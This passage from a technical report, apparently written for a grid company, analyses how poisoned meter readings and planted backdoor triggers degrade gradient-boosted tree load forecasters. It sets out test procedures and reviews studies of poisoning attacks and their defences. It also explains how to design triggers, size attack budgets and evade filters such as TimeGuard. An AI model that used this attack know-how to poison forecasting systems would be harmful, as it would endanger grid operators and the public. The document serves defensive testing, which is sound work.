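The rows after hour s have true targets but false features. Suppose the load was 1,000 MW in two successive hours and someone reports 1,100 MW for the first. In the row for the second hour, lag 1 is 1,100 MW and the target is 1,000 MW. The trees group that row with hours that actually followed a load of 1,100 MW and whose targets average, say, 1,100 MW. The misplaced row has a residual of −100 MW relative to the others, so in a leaf of 20 rows it can lower their forecasts by up to 5 MW.

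So the same false reading raises forecasts in one part of the table and lowers them in another. A wrong lag can do as much damage as a wrong target but often does less, because the row's other features, such as lag 2 and lag 24, are still correct and later splits may return the row to its proper group.

The two kinds of error differ most when the false value is extreme. A split uses only the order of the feature values. If the highest true load is 1,400 MW, false lags of 1,500 and 15,000 MW both rank last, so an exact search finds the same groupings and gains for both. In a linear regression, the larger value would affect the slope far more. The size of an error in the target of hour s does matter, because a tenfold larger error shifts the leaf value ten times as far. Size also matters for the rolling mean, because a larger error moves the mean further and can therefore change its rank. Where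 the true load was 1,000 MW, a reading of 1,500 MW moves the mean by 3 MW in each of 168 rows, and one of 15,000 MW moves it by 83 MW.

Labovich (2025) explains in *A Case for Library-Level k-Means Binning in Histogram Gradient-Boosted Trees* that the major libraries place histogram bin edges so that each bin holds about the same number of rows. In the grid company's table, 256 bins hold about 68 rows each. One extreme lag changes the ranks slightly and moves an edge by at most one row, a negligible distance in megawatts. The larger effect is that no split on that feature can isolate the false row, because it shares the top bin with about 67 ordinary ones.

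Labovich measured how such pooling affects error. On a dataset of Brazilian house rents with some extreme values, equal-count bins gave 2.5 times the mean squared error of an exact search, and equal-width bins gave 9.4 times. On most of the 18 regression datasets, the choice of method made little difference. In simulations with 1% outliers, bins that grouped similar values cut the error by nearly 90% compared with equal-count bins when each bin held 64 to 128 rows, a range that includes the grid company's 68. The extreme values in these tests were genuine and helped to predict the target, so the results do not show how much a false value would increase the error.

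Equal-width bins are more exposed to a single extreme reading. H2O, another open-source machine-learning library, uses them by default and warns in *histogram type* that splits can be less accurate when a feature is highly skewed. Its default is 20 bins, with more near the top of the tree. If a node's loads range from 600 to 1,400 MW, each of 20 bins covers 40 MW. One false value of 10,000 MW widens each bin to 470 MW, leaving only one cut within the ordinary range, at 1,070 MW.

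In H2O, the damage is usually temporary. H2O recalculates the range at every node, as *nbins* describes, so the bins narrow again once a split has removed the false value. Such a split occurs only if it improves the fit. According to *Histograms and Binning*, rows with an extreme value are never split off if their average target equals that of the rows around them, though in practice they usually are split off eventually. LightGBM computes its bins once, when it builds the dataset, so every tree uses the same bin edges.

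Aragón Mladosich and Croux compared the two kinds of alteration. They trained XGBoost with squared loss on 700 simulated, non-temporal rows and tested it on 300 clean ones. Some training rows had false targets, and others were leverage points, which are rows with extreme features. A leverage point is good if its target follows the true relation and bad otherwise. They repeated each test 100 times and averaged the root mean squared errors.

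| Training data | 5% of rows altered, 10 features | 20% of rows altered, 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.27 | 1.68 |
| False targets | 1.96 | 12.28 |
| Good leverage points | 2.23 | 3.58 |
| Bad leverage points | 2.58 | 4.09 |

Altered features did more harm than false targets in the first setting, but less in the second. The figure of 12.28 is unstable (standard error 5.85) because the target errors came from a distribution that produces mostly small values and occasionally an enormous one. Even good leverage points raised the error. Their features lay far outside the ordinary range, and their targets, which followed the true relation, could also be extreme, so the trees may have used many of their splits to fit these points.

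A load forecaster would probably react less to a false lag than these figures imply. The simulation shifted every feature of a chosen row, but one false reading fully changes only one lag per row. The trees also had only one split each, which makes it hard to confine an unusual row to a small leaf.

These tests used XGBoost's exact search, not its default histogram method. Aragón Mladosich and Croux report that in exploratory runs LightGBM was considerably more vulnerable to outliers than XGBoost, even with robust losses, and they suspect its histogram-based splitting is the cause. They give no figures, and LightGBM also grows trees differently. A company that uses either library should test the splitting method it runs.

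An attacker can also alter features and targets consistently. If someone adds 20 MW to every reading for 90 days, then after the first week nearly every row has the same 20 MW error in its target, all its lags and its rolling mean. Such rows are largely consistent with a model that forecasts the next hour mainly from the last one. The clearest contradictions are in rows at the start and end of the period, which contain both true and false readings. This attack would therefore damage the one-hour model less than one might expect from 2,160 false readings.

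### Limits on the forecast and feedback between steps

When every leaf holds a constant, a boosted forecast cannot exceed the starting value plus the sum of each tree's largest leaf value. This limit prevents the model from extending a trend indefinitely, but it also limits the effect of some errors. If a faulty meter sends the finished model a reading of 15,000 MW, the lag 1 splits lead to the same leaves as they would for 1,500 MW. In a linear model with a weight of 0.8 on lag 1, the difference would add 10,800 MW to the next forecast. LightGBM has an option, off by default, that fits a linear formula in each leaf, and turning it on removes this protection.

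The training targets set the limit, however, so poisoning can move it. False targets of 15,000 MW can produce leaf values higher than any true load would justify. An attacker can also lower the limit, for example by cutting the 100 highest readings by 10%. The model then has few or no examples of true peak load and will tend to forecast too little on the coldest evenings.

Recursive forecasting adds a further route, because each forecast becomes an input to the next. Suppose poisoning makes every one-hour forecast 5 MW too high even when its inputs are correct, and an extra 1 MW in lag 1 raises the next forecast by 0.8 MW on average. Ignoring the other features, the error after h steps is

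5 × (1 − 0.8^h)/(1 − 0.8)

This gives an error of 5 MW at the first step, 9 MW at the second and almost 25 MW at the 24th. If the poisoning affects only one evening hour, the 5 MW error shrinks by a fifth at each later step and falls below 1 MW after eight hours.

Individual forecasts will move in jumps rather than along this smooth curve, because an error in lag 1 matters only when it moves the value across a threshold. The ceiling on the sum of leaf values applies at every step, so the error cannot grow without limit the way it can in a linear model whose weights amplify the model's own output. It can still become several times larger than the error measured in a one-hour test, so a company that forecasts a day ahead should measure the damage at all 24 steps.

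## Measuring how much contamination raises forecast error

To measure how much contamination raises forecast error, a tester trains the same forecaster on the original series and on an altered copy, then compares the two models' errors on data that the attacker cannot have changed. The comparison is meaningful only if nothing else differs between the two runs.

### A test procedure

Suppose the grid company's archive covers two calendar years, and the company has since collected another 2,160 readings, from January to March. It could measure the damage in six steps:

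1. Train on the archive and test on the three months that follow. The test period has to include a January, because the attacker in the threat statement wants to lower forecasts for January evenings.
2. Check the test readings against a record that the attacker cannot change, such as the transmission operator's own meters.
3. Train a reference model on the archive as it stands, with settings chosen on verified readings.
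4. Copy the archive, alter some raw readings in the copy, and only then compute the targets, lags and rolling means.
5. Retrain on the altered copy with the same settings and random seed, and run both models on the same test rows.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with different readings altered, at several contamination rates.

The features for the first 168 test hours use readings from the archive. The company should compute them from the unaltered version, or it will measure the effect of altered inputs together with that of altered training data. The reference model is also trained on the archive, so if the archive already contains false readings, the test measures only the additional error from the added ones.

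Reasonable rates to start with are 0.1%, 1% and 5% of readings, both scattered at random and in one continuous block. The two patterns touch very different numbers of rows:

| Readings altered | Number of readings | Rows touched if scattered | Rows touched if in one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18 | 16% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 175 | 82% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 876 | Almost 100% | 6.0% |

Many of the affected rows in the scattered tests have only a slightly wrong rolling mean. At 1% contamination, about 23% of all rows have a false target or lag. A block of 175 readings lasts about a week, so its effect will depend on the season it falls in, and the company should test the block in several positions.

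Twenty random placements for each rate and pattern would require 120 retrained models. The company should report the median and the worst result, because an average can hide a few damaging placements. If training randomly samples rows or features, the company should also vary the training seed. These random tests mainly represent accidental errors, so the attack in the threat statement needs a separate run in which a search chooses the altered readings.

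For each test, the company should report the clean error (that of the reference model), the poisoned error, and two comparisons:

ratio = poisoned error / clean error

shift = average of (poisoned forecast − reference forecast) over the hours that matter

The ratio can be misleading on its own. Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, used the same ratio to measure how models react to failing sensors. Two neural networks had the lowest and highest clean error of all the models, yet the more accurate one, ModernTCN, had the highest ratio, 2.11, while PatchTSMixer had a ratio of only 1.40. Brandt and colleagues also recorded the severity of sensor failure at which each model became no better than always predicting the training average. The grid company could record the lowest contamination rate at which its model does worse than repeating last week's value.

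The shift matters because a targeted attack barely changes the average error. Suppose the reference model has a root mean squared error of 25 MW, and poisoning lowers the 18:00 forecasts on all 22 January weekdays by 50 MW. If the original errors on those evenings average zero and no other forecast changes, the error over the 2,160 test hours rises only to 25.5 MW, a ratio of 1.02. The shift for those evenings is −50 MW, the change the attacker intended.

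### Shortcuts that give wrong answers

Setting aside a random 20% of the rows for testing, a common shortcut, leaks test targets into training when the table holds lagged readings. The target of a test row is also lag 1 of the next row, which has an 80% chance of being in the training set.

A random split also puts altered readings in both the training and test sets. Suppose an attacker has cut January evening readings by 10%, from 1,300 to 1,170 MW. A model that has learned to forecast 1,170 MW will look accurate on the altered test evenings, although the true load was 130 MW higher. Scattered errors can instead make an undamaged model look worse. If 1% of the test targets are wrong by 100 MW, its root mean squared error appears to rise from 25 to about 27 MW.

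Tuning on poisoned data can also lead the company to select a more vulnerable model. Suppose it chooses the minimum leaf size by comparing errors on the second January in the archive, which the attacker has also cut. A small minimum that lets the trees reproduce the cut may score better than a larger one that averages the cut evenings with true ones. *Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks* (Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar limit on a defence that gives less weight to contributors with high validation errors. The defence works only if the validation data are clean or the false pattern is too irregular for a model to learn.

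Keeping the settings fixed, as in the six steps, isolates the effect of the training data. But a company that normally tunes on its archive should also retune on the altered copy and report that result separately, because it better reflects what would happen in an attack.

Another shortcut is to build the table first and then alter some of its rows. This often understates the damage, because changing 1% of the targets affects only 1% of the rows, while changing 1% of the readings can affect 82%. It can also overstate the damage. The 90-day bias of 20 MW leaves most rows consistent when it enters through the readings. If the tester adds the 20 MW only to the targets of those 2,160 rows, the lags no longer match the targets. When the trees cannot separate these rows from the rest, the model learns to forecast about 2.5 MW too much on average.

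### The lack of direct tests

No published experiment appears to falsify part of a time series, rebuild the lag features and measure how much a boosted-tree forecaster's error rises. In 2024 Calzavara and colleagues noted that research on poisoning had largely neglected decision trees. Studies that poison a forecaster's training data have mostly tested linear and neural models. *Integrating Data Intrusion Defense Strategy in PV Power Forecasting Framework* (2024), for example, describes poisoning that degrades short-term solar forecasts even when the operator screens for outliers, but the most accurate forecaster in its tests was a neural network. Aragón Mladosich and Croux contaminated XGBoost's training data, but their simulated rows had no time order.

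Each available experiment differs from the grid company's case in at least one important way. Some change the training series but use models other than boosted trees, some change the training labels of boosted-tree classifiers, and some change only the inputs to a model that has already been trained.

### Load-forecasting benchmarks

The first systematic tests on load data used the public dataset from the Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2012. Luo, Hong and Fang (2018), in *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks*, multiplied historical loads by random factors drawn from normal or uniform distributions. They then forecast the following year using that year's actual temperatures.

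One study compared four models: multiple linear regression, a neural network, support vector regression and fuzzy interaction regression, which replaces fixed coefficients with imprecise ones. Support vector regression, which ignores small errors and penalises larger ones in proportion to their size, was the most robust. Linear regression was a close second, and fuzzy regression was the least robust. None gave satisfactory forecasts under large attacks.

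Later tests on the same competition data show the errors more clearly. Researchers cut some of the loads from 2004 to 2006, trained models on the altered data and forecast the loads for 2007. The table shows the mean absolute percentage error with 40% of the training loads altered. L1 regression is linear regression that minimises absolute instead of squared errors.

| Model | Loads cut by 10% | Loads cut by 50% | Loads cut by 90% |
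|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 6.97% | 20.93% | 35.97% |
| Neural network | 7.17% | 20.87% | 36.77% |
| Support vector regression | 6.95% | 20.92% | 34.54% |
| L1 regression | 6.64% | 8.05% | 8.59% |
| Random forest | 6.59% | 5.69% | 5.70% |

The loss functions explain the linear regression results. A model fitted with squared loss follows the average load, which falls by 36% when 40% of the loads are cut by 90%. L1 regression follows the median, which changes much less as long as most of the loads are unaltered.

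The random forest result is more surprising, because forests normally also predict averages of the training targets in each leaf. If true and false loads were mixed evenly among similar hours, those averages should also have fallen by about 36%. A likely explanation is that the trees could separate the false hours from the true ones, perhaps because the false hours formed distinct periods. The forest's error was highest, at 7.15%, when the loads were cut by 20%, and lower for most larger cuts. This fits the explanation, because a split that separates false hours from true ones reduces training error more when the cuts are larger. Random sampling doesn't explain the result, since each tree's sample would contain about the same share of false loads.

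A boosted forecaster with squared loss might behave the same way. It could separate a long block of very low loads if a feature identified that period, but it would have more difficulty with errors scattered among similar hours. The forest's result is therefore a good reason to test both patterns, but weak evidence that boosted trees resist poisoning in general.

Luo, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *A robust support vector regression model for electric load forecasting*, report that earlier robust regressions failed when attacks affected more than 40% of the data. Their own model first fits an L1 regression and then gives each hour a weight:

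weight = e^(−|u|)

Here u measures how far the hour's absolute residual is from the median absolute residual, relative to the typical distance. An hour with u = 0 has full weight, and one with u = 3 has a weight of about 0.05. In tests that altered most of the historical loads, the model was more accurate than the earlier robust regressions on both the 2012 competition data and New England data. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the weight falls quickly and can also discount true readings.

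This model uses a trend, calendar variables and temperature as inputs, but no past loads, so each altered load changes only one training target. The 40% figure therefore does not apply to a forecaster with lag features.

*Robustness of Short-Term Wind Power Forecasting against False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) compared six models after adding false data to historical wind records. A support vector machine was the most robust for single-value forecasts, and a nearest-neighbour method for probabilistic forecasts. As with load forecasting, none of the models was accurate under very strong attacks.

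### Boosted trees trained on false labels

*Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (Bhargava and Stamp, 2025) compares ten models, including boosting methods, trained to sort 8,054 malicious programs into seven families. Bhargava and Stamp randomly changed between 10% and 100% of the training labels in each family, in steps of 10 percentage points.

On clean labels, the three boosting methods all reached an accuracy of about 98% or more. They reacted differently to false labels:

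| Method | Result as more labels were flipped |
|---|---|
| Gradient boosting machine (GBM) | Remained accurate, with results comparable to those of a simple neural network, the most robust model |
| XGBoost | Lost accuracy in much the same way as a random forest, but was slightly more robust |
| LightGBM | Almost identical to XGBoost and well below GBM |

The random forest's accuracy fell almost steadily until about 60% of the labels were false, while a support vector machine's accuracy barely changed up to that point. It is unclear why GBM did so much better than XGBoost and LightGBM, which are based on the same idea. Differences in settings such as tree depth could be responsible, so the result does not prove that one library is safer than another. The grid company should compare libraries only after matching their tree sizes, learning rates and numbers of trees as closely as possible.

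False labels in a seven-class problem also do less harm than false loads. If 30% of the labels in a group of similar programs are false and spread evenly over the six other families, each wrong family gets 5% of the labels and the correct family keeps a clear majority. But if 30% of the targets in a leaf are 100 MW too high, the leaf's average rises by 30 MW, so errors in the same direction affect a regression long before they form a majority.

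### Poisoned training in federated energy forecasting

Sievers and colleagues tested what happens in federated learning when one building trains on false data. In federated learning, several participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Here the participants are buildings. Each trains on its own meter readings and sends its model weights to a server, which averages them.

They used half-hourly data from 20 Australian homes and forecast load, solar generation and net demand (load minus solar generation). Both forecasters were neural networks: a standard multilayer perceptron and a mixture of experts, which combines several small networks. The server averaged the homes' models in pairs, so the attacked home contributed half of each shared model.

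The attack altered the energy values at every time step of that building's training data. Some tests used uniform random noise, while others used noise from a second neural network, trained to maximise a substitute forecaster's error. Both types of noise had the same limit. The table shows the average increase in error across the two forecasters for the buildings whose data were unaltered.

| Noise limit (normalised data) | Load, random noise | Load, optimised noise | Solar, random noise | Solar, optimised noise |
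|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4% | 20% | 10% | 41% |
| 0.6 | 14% | 26% | 26% | 93% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 46% | 41% | 131% |

At the highest limit, optimised noise raised the solar error about three times as much as random noise. This is strong evidence that a test with random errors can greatly understate the effect of a deliberate attack. The effect also depended on the model, as the same noise raised the solar error by 152% for the perceptron and 109% for the mixture of experts. Larger changes were not always worse, since optimised noise raised the net demand error by 49% at a limit of 0.6 but by only 27% at 0.9.

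These percentages should not be used as estimates for boosted trees. Trees have no weights that a server could average in this way, and the attack corrupted all of one participant's data rather than just a few readings. The attack's formula also changes the inputs but keeps the true targets, which someone who can alter only the raw series cannot do.

### Tests that alter only prediction inputs

Virtual sensing means estimating a quantity that is hard to measure, such as a tyre's temperature, from other sensors. The virtual sensing benchmark by Brandt and colleagues covers nine datasets, including air quality, battery charge and racing cars. It compares XGBoost and CatBoost with four neural networks and three variants of one network trained to withstand faults.

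Under corruption, XGBoost had the best average rank for error, at 2.3, and CatBoost was second at 2.6. XGBoost's average error was 1.28 times its clean error. But on the vehicle dataset, at least one sensor fault made XGBoost no better than predicting the training average, even at the lowest severity.

Brandt and colleagues trained XGBoost and the other baseline models on uncorrupted data, then altered one sensor at a time in the test inputs. These alterations could not change the splits or leaf values, as poisoned training data can, so the results don't show that XGBoost withstands poisoning.

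A solar forecasting study found a different ranking of models, even for altered inputs. Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Robustness of Transformer, Long Short-Term Memory, and Light Gradient Boosting Machine Models*, trained three models on a year of clean data from a 50 MW plant in Vietnam. They then increased the solar radiation readings in the test inputs by random amounts of up to 50% of the maximum. LightGBM's error grew the most and the transformer's the least.

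The comparison put LightGBM at a disadvantage because its inputs were only the current weather readings, while the two neural models also received data from the previous 24 hours, including the plant's true past output. Nguyen and Pham deliberately left out lag features to compare models with and without built-in memory. With clean lag features, LightGBM would have had other information to rely on. The test also covered only three days in March and three in June.

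The grid company could turn the virtual-sensing benchmark into a poisoning test by applying the benchmark's ten fault types, such as a constant offset, slow drift and a sensor stuck at one value, to the archive before building the features. In the benchmark, stuck sensors raised prediction error the most, to 1.92 times its clean level on average, and mild clipping of high and low values raised it the least, to 1.07 times. The faults could rank differently when they are in the training data, because clipping would remove the highest loads from the targets and so lower the highest load the model can forecast.

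## Testing for hidden triggers planted in the training data

A forecaster with a backdoor can have a normal error on clean test data, because it makes false forecasts only when the trigger is in the input. Even if the trigger occasionally occurs naturally, it would barely raise the average error, as with the targeted attack on January evenings. Nguyen and colleagues trained three neural forecasters on traffic data, with and without planted triggers. The average clean error was 17.58 without triggers, 17.63 with a fixed random trigger and 18.79 with triggers designed to evade a particular defence.

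### What to measure instead

To test for this weakness, the company has to plant a trigger of its own in a copy of the archive, rebuild the table and retrain. It then runs the altered model and the reference model on the same test hours, first with the true recent readings and then with the trigger written into them. This gives, for each hour:

trigger effect = (change in the altered model's forecast) − (change in the reference model's forecast)

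The subtraction is necessary because the trigger changes lag features, which affects any model's forecast. If the trigger lowers the reference forecast by 15 MW and the altered model's forecast by 70 MW, the backdoor accounts for 55 MW. This correction can be large. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) found that one trigger made even a clean model predict the attacker's class in most cases on HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset.

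Studies of classifiers usually report the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's class. A forecaster has no classes, so the company needs a threshold. It could measure the share of triggered hours in which the trigger effect is at least 50 MW in the attacker's direction. A success rate also needs a baseline. If 99.8% of the card payments in a dataset are legitimate, a 99.9% success rate for an attack that makes the model classify payments as legitimate means little unless the test excludes the payments that really were legitimate.

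The company should report the trigger effect, the success rate and the clean error together. A high clean error would mean that the attack had damaged the model in general, so ordinary monitoring might catch it. Together, these numbers measure how easily a trigger could be planted in a model with the company's features and settings. They can't be used to determine whether the archive already contains somebody else's trigger, because the tester has to know the pattern to insert it.

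### How a tree learns a trigger

Suppose the trigger is a particular combination of values in lags 1, 2 and 3, each of them ordinary on its own. A tree can isolate a narrow band of one feature with two splits, one at each edge. Three lags need at most six splits, which is XGBoost's default maximum depth. Rows that fall within all three bands reach the same leaf, and if their targets are false, the leaf value will be false too.

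The algorithm makes these splits only if they reduce the training loss, and separating a consistent group of poisoned rows can reduce it substantially. Suppose a node has 400 clean rows whose residuals are 0 and 25 poisoned rows whose residuals are −100 MW. With squared loss, λ = 1 and γ = 0, separating the 25 poisoned rows gains about 112,900. Separating a single poisoned row from 424 clean ones would gain only about 2,500. The gain is about 45 times larger for the 25 rows because their residuals are the same and the penalty λ matters less in a larger leaf.

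A zigzag like the one described earlier is harder for a tree to learn than a trigger with fixed values, because each split compares one feature with a fixed number. Splits that detect a 20 MW zigzag around a load of 700 MW would not detect the same zigzag around 1,300 MW. The trees would have to learn the pattern again at each load level, unless the table also contains differences between successive lags. A test should therefore include a trigger with fixed values as well as one with a fixed shape.

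Poisoned rows can have a leaf to themselves only if there are enough of them to meet the minimum leaf size. With a minimum of 20, fewer than 20 poisoned rows must share their leaf with clean ones. How much protection sharing gives depends on whether the clean rows stay the same from tree to tree. The next table assumes leaves of exactly 20 rows, false targets 100 MW too low, λ = 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 trees. In the last column, each tree groups the poisoned rows with different clean rows whose residuals are still 0.

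| Poisoned rows in the leaf | Shift if the clean rows stay the same | Shift if the clean rows change in every tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 MW | −38 MW |
| 5 | −25 MW | −91 MW |
| 10 | −50 MW | −99 MW |
| 20 | −100 MW | −100 MW |

Results for real trees should fall between the two columns, because clean rows change leaves but also keep some of the error from earlier trees. The minimum leaf size weakens a small backdoor but does not rule it out.

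### Shifted copies in a lag table

An attacker can't confine a trigger in a time series to one training row. If the trigger occupies the three readings before hour s, it fills lags 1 to 3 in the row for hour s, lags 2 to 4 in the next row, and so on until it fills lags 22 to 24. The full pattern appears in 22 successive rows, the first with the false target and the other 21 with true targets. Those 21 rows do little to weaken the association the model learns from the first, because the trigger is in different columns and splits on lags 1 to 3 send them down other branches.

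Each planted copy requires altering four readings, three for the trigger and one for the target. The attacker in the company's threat statement may change 100 readings, enough to plant 25 copies and produce 25 poisoned rows, just above LightGBM's default minimum of 20 rows per leaf. A six-reading trigger requires seven altered readings per copy, so the attacker could plant only 14 copies.

The trigger's position also limits its effect on forecasts. To lower the 18:00 forecast, the attacker must place the pattern in the readings for 15:00, 16:00 and 17:00. An hour later, the pattern has moved to lags 2 to 4 and the splits no longer match it. A recursive forecaster still carries the error into later forecasts. Under the direct strategy, only the one-hour model was trained on the false target immediately after the trigger. To make all 24 forecasts wrong, an attacker would also have to alter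 the 24 readings after each trigger, so 100 altered readings would be enough for only three copies.

### Experiments on boosted trees

Severi and colleagues attacked malware classifiers in 2020, including a LightGBM model, but the closest test to load forecasting comes from insurance. In *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*, Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024) trained LightGBM to predict the amount that customers would claim on their health insurance, a regression task, and to detect fraud in vehicle claims. They added rows that shared a fixed pattern, such as a certain city, disease and job, together with a low claim or the label "not fraudulent". They then checked 20 other inputs that had the same pattern but differed in most other features.

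| | Health claims | Vehicle fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Training rows | 11,123 | 12,335 |
| Minimum rows per leaf | 27 | 170 |
| Learning rate | 0.225 | 0.039 |
| Identical rows added | One halved the forecast for that row | In most cases at least 200 to change the decision |
| Varied rows added | A few lowered the forecasts | No success with up to 1,000 |
| Effect on clean test data | None noticeable | None noticeable |

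In the health model, one added row halved a forecast even though every leaf had to hold at least 27 rows. The calculation with changing clean rows suggests how this could happen. With the study's leaf minimum and learning rate, a single false row would move its own forecast about two-thirds of the way to the false value after 129 trees and 98% of the way after 469, and the study's settings include both tree counts. The forecasts for the 20 other inputs also fell quickly, so the model had not just memorised one customer. However, the numerical features of those inputs differed only slightly from those of the added row, and Kühlem and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish a trigger from plain similarity here.

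The fraud model's resistance can't be credited only to its minimum of 170 rows per leaf. That model also had far fewer trees and a lower learning rate, and it counted each fraudulent row about 60 times, so rows labelled "not fraudulent" had to outweigh much more heavily weighted fraudulent rows. When the researchers raised only the number of leaves, from 52 to 100 or 150, the attack worked no better. A version with up to 500 leaves per tree, a minimum of 20 rows per leaf and more trees was far less robust, but the researchers changed these settings together, so their separate effects are unknown. In the health model, they reduced only the number of leaves, from 41 to 25 and then to 10, and the smaller trees resisted better but had a higher error on clean data.

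The grid company should treat the single-row result as a warning rather than an estimate, since an attacker can't insert a row into a single series. The lack of categories in load readings is less reassuring, because the pattern that consisted mostly of body measurements worked about as well as the other two, which included a particular city and disease.

Backdoors work even more reliably on XGBoost classifiers. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) designed a trigger by following the gradients of TabNet, a neural network for tables. They added the trigger to some of the training rows, changed those rows' labels to the attacker's class, and trained XGBoost on the result. With 1% of the rows poisoned, the success rate was 94% to 95% on a bank-marketing dataset of 11,162 rows, about 99% on census data, and close to 100% on forest-cover and card-payment datasets. Accuracy on clean data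 fell by less than one percentage point.

The optimised trigger was hardly necessary against XGBoost. Tajalli and colleagues also tried a version of BadNets, an older attack that sets a few features to random valid values. With 2% of the rows poisoned, its success rate on XGBoost was 99.98% on the census data and 99.7% on the bank data, slightly better than CatBack's. On TabNet, it reached only 53% on the census data, compared with CatBack's 97%. Trees lack a usable gradient, which makes it hard to optimise poison against them, but these results suggest that this gives little protection against backdoors. A trigger designed with access to only 10% of the data still succeeded in 83% of cases on the bank data and at least 95% on the other datasets.

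Pleiter and colleagues tested a trigger closer to the three-lag one. They set three features to their most common values, after checking that no clean row had all three at once. XGBoost learned the combination at low poisoning rates, with success rates of about 100%. They also tried adding the trigger only to rows already in the attacker's desired class, so that no label was false. On the forest data, success then grew much more slowly. In a load series, the equivalent would be to place the trigger just before real drops in load, so that the poisoned rows' targets stay true.

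All of the XGBoost experiments used tables without time order, and their attackers edited finished rows. Planting a three-reading trigger in 1% of the grid company's rows, or 174 rows, would take about 700 altered readings. That is seven times the budget in the threat statement, so the company needs its own test with 25 copies of the trigger.

### Backdoors in neural forecasters

Research on backdoors in forecasting began with neural models. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the first such attack was BackTime, which Lin and colleagues published in 2024. The attacker chooses some time stamps and some variables (channels) in a multivariate series, and a second neural network generates a trigger to fit each chosen place. The attacker then overwrites the readings just before each time stamp with the trigger and those just after it with the desired pattern. As in the grid company's threat statement,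 the attacker needs write access to the series but not to the training process.

BadTime, a 2025 attack by Xiang and colleagues, targets long-term forecasts and spreads its trigger over several variables and delays. It assumes the attacker controls the training process and all input variables. This much stronger assumption would not hold for an outsider who has broken into one meter.

In a 2025 competition on spacecraft telemetry, contestants had to work out the fixed triggers hidden in forecasting models. They had clean data and clean models of the same design for comparison. A company that suspects its whole archive would have neither. But if the grid company has even one verified year, it can train a comparison model on that year and look for inputs on which its forecasts differ sharply from the suspect model's.

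### Why defences built for classifiers fail on forecasts

Nguyen and colleagues adapted 13 defences from classification and tested them on neural forecasters. In most of their experiments, attacks altered 30% of the channels at 3% of the time stamps. They measured the triggered error, which is the distance between the forecast and the attacker's desired pattern, so a good defence makes it larger. A defence that ruins the forecasts also makes it larger, so they combined it with the clean error in one rating:

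rating = ½ × [1 + max(0, 1 − P₀/P) − max(0, 1 − C₀/C)]

P and C are the triggered and clean errors with the defence, and P₀ and C₀ are the same errors without it. A rating of 0.5 means the defence has no net benefit.

Defences that look for suspicious training examples scored between 0.47 and 0.54 on the traffic data. They assess each window of readings as a whole, so the clean channels mask the few altered ones. Defences based on training loss did no better, because the forecasters soon fitted the poisoned windows as closely as the clean ones. Many other classification defences examine one class at a time, which is impossible when the target is a number.

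Methods that detect triggers in live inputs were barely better than guessing and slowed forecasting by a factor of 4 to 100. The partial successes came from defences that retrain or repair the model with verified clean data. PDB, the most effective of these defences, plants a harmless backdoor to override the attacker's.

### What TimeGuard does and what trees could use

TimeGuard, the defence that Nguyen and colleagues propose, needs no verified data. It judges each channel separately, so it can reject a window for one meter and keep it for the others. It works in three steps:

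1. Train a second model for ten passes over the data to reconstruct the past from the future, and keep the 20% of windows it reconstructs best. The attack links the trigger to what follows but creates no equally reliable link in the other direction.
2. Compare each window with its 20 or 32 most similar windows, and keep the 20% that resemble their neighbours least. Poisoned windows have to resemble one another for the model to learn the trigger.
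3. Train the forecaster on windows that pass both filters, then gradually admit more, up to half of the data. New windows must have a low training loss and must not closely resemble those still excluded.

The table gives average errors for three neural forecasters under the BackTime attack. The units differ between datasets.

| Data | Clean error, no defence | Clean error, TimeGuard | Triggered error, no defence | Triggered error, PDB | Triggered error, TimeGuard |
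|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 17.6 | 18.0 | 14.2 | 22.4 | 39.3 |
| Weather | 10.8 | 10.7 | 15.9 | 56.4 | 66.5 |
| Electricity transformers | 1.11 | 1.27 | 0.81 | 1.42 | 1.44 |

TimeGuard did well on the traffic and weather data. On the transformer data, it was no better than PDB against this attack and raised the clean error by 14%. This result matters here because the transformer data are the closest of the three to electricity load. An attacker who knew the defence and designed triggers to pass both filters reduced its rating on the traffic data from 0.81 to 0.74. Training with TimeGuard took about 1.6 times as long as training without a defence.

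TimeGuard's rating fell to about 0.5 when it did not judge channels separately. The grid company would lose the benefit of judging channels separately if it summed its 20 meters into one series before training. If it kept them apart, an intruder who altered one meter would leave the other 19 channels clean. TimeGuard still had a rating of 0.75 when the attack altered every channel, so it has some use on a single series.

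The second filter could be used with boosted trees unchanged, since it uses only the data. Its similarity measure gives most weight to the readings around the boundary between past and future, where a trigger in lags 1 to 3 would sit, so it would probably miss one in lag 168. The first filter could use a boosted model trained on the reversed series, although nobody seems to have tested this. Both filters might discard many true readings, because ordinary weekday loads also resemble one another closely. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their method works less well when the trigger looks like a common pattern.

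The third step depends more on how neural networks train. A neural network updates all its weights on each pass, so a window's influence can fade after the window is removed from the training data. Boosting leaves earlier trees fixed, so a poisoned row that helped shape them keeps its effect. Each time the company changed the set of rows, it would have to retrain from the start or use a method that removes the influence of rows from a trained model.

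### Spectral signatures without neural activations

The most effective defence that Pleiter and colleagues tried was spectral signatures, which they ran on TabNet. It looks for poisoned rows in the network's activations, the numbers its internal units produce for each input. The defender records 64 of these numbers for every training row, finds the direction in which the rows vary most, and scores each row by how strongly it aligns with that direction. Poisoned rows tend to have unusual scores because the trigger produces similar activations in all of them.

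The scores separated poisoned from clean rows in most of their tests, but the defence mostly failed once the attacker chose trigger values that were common among rows of the desired class. The poisoned rows were still visible in the forest data, but an unaffected class showed a similar pattern, so a defender could easily have removed the wrong rows. The defence failed in more than 75% of cases against CatBack, even though Tajalli and colleagues gave the defender the true number of poisoned rows and let it remove 1.5 times that many. It gave no real benefit in the forecasting tests, where its ratings ranged from 0.48 to 0.54.

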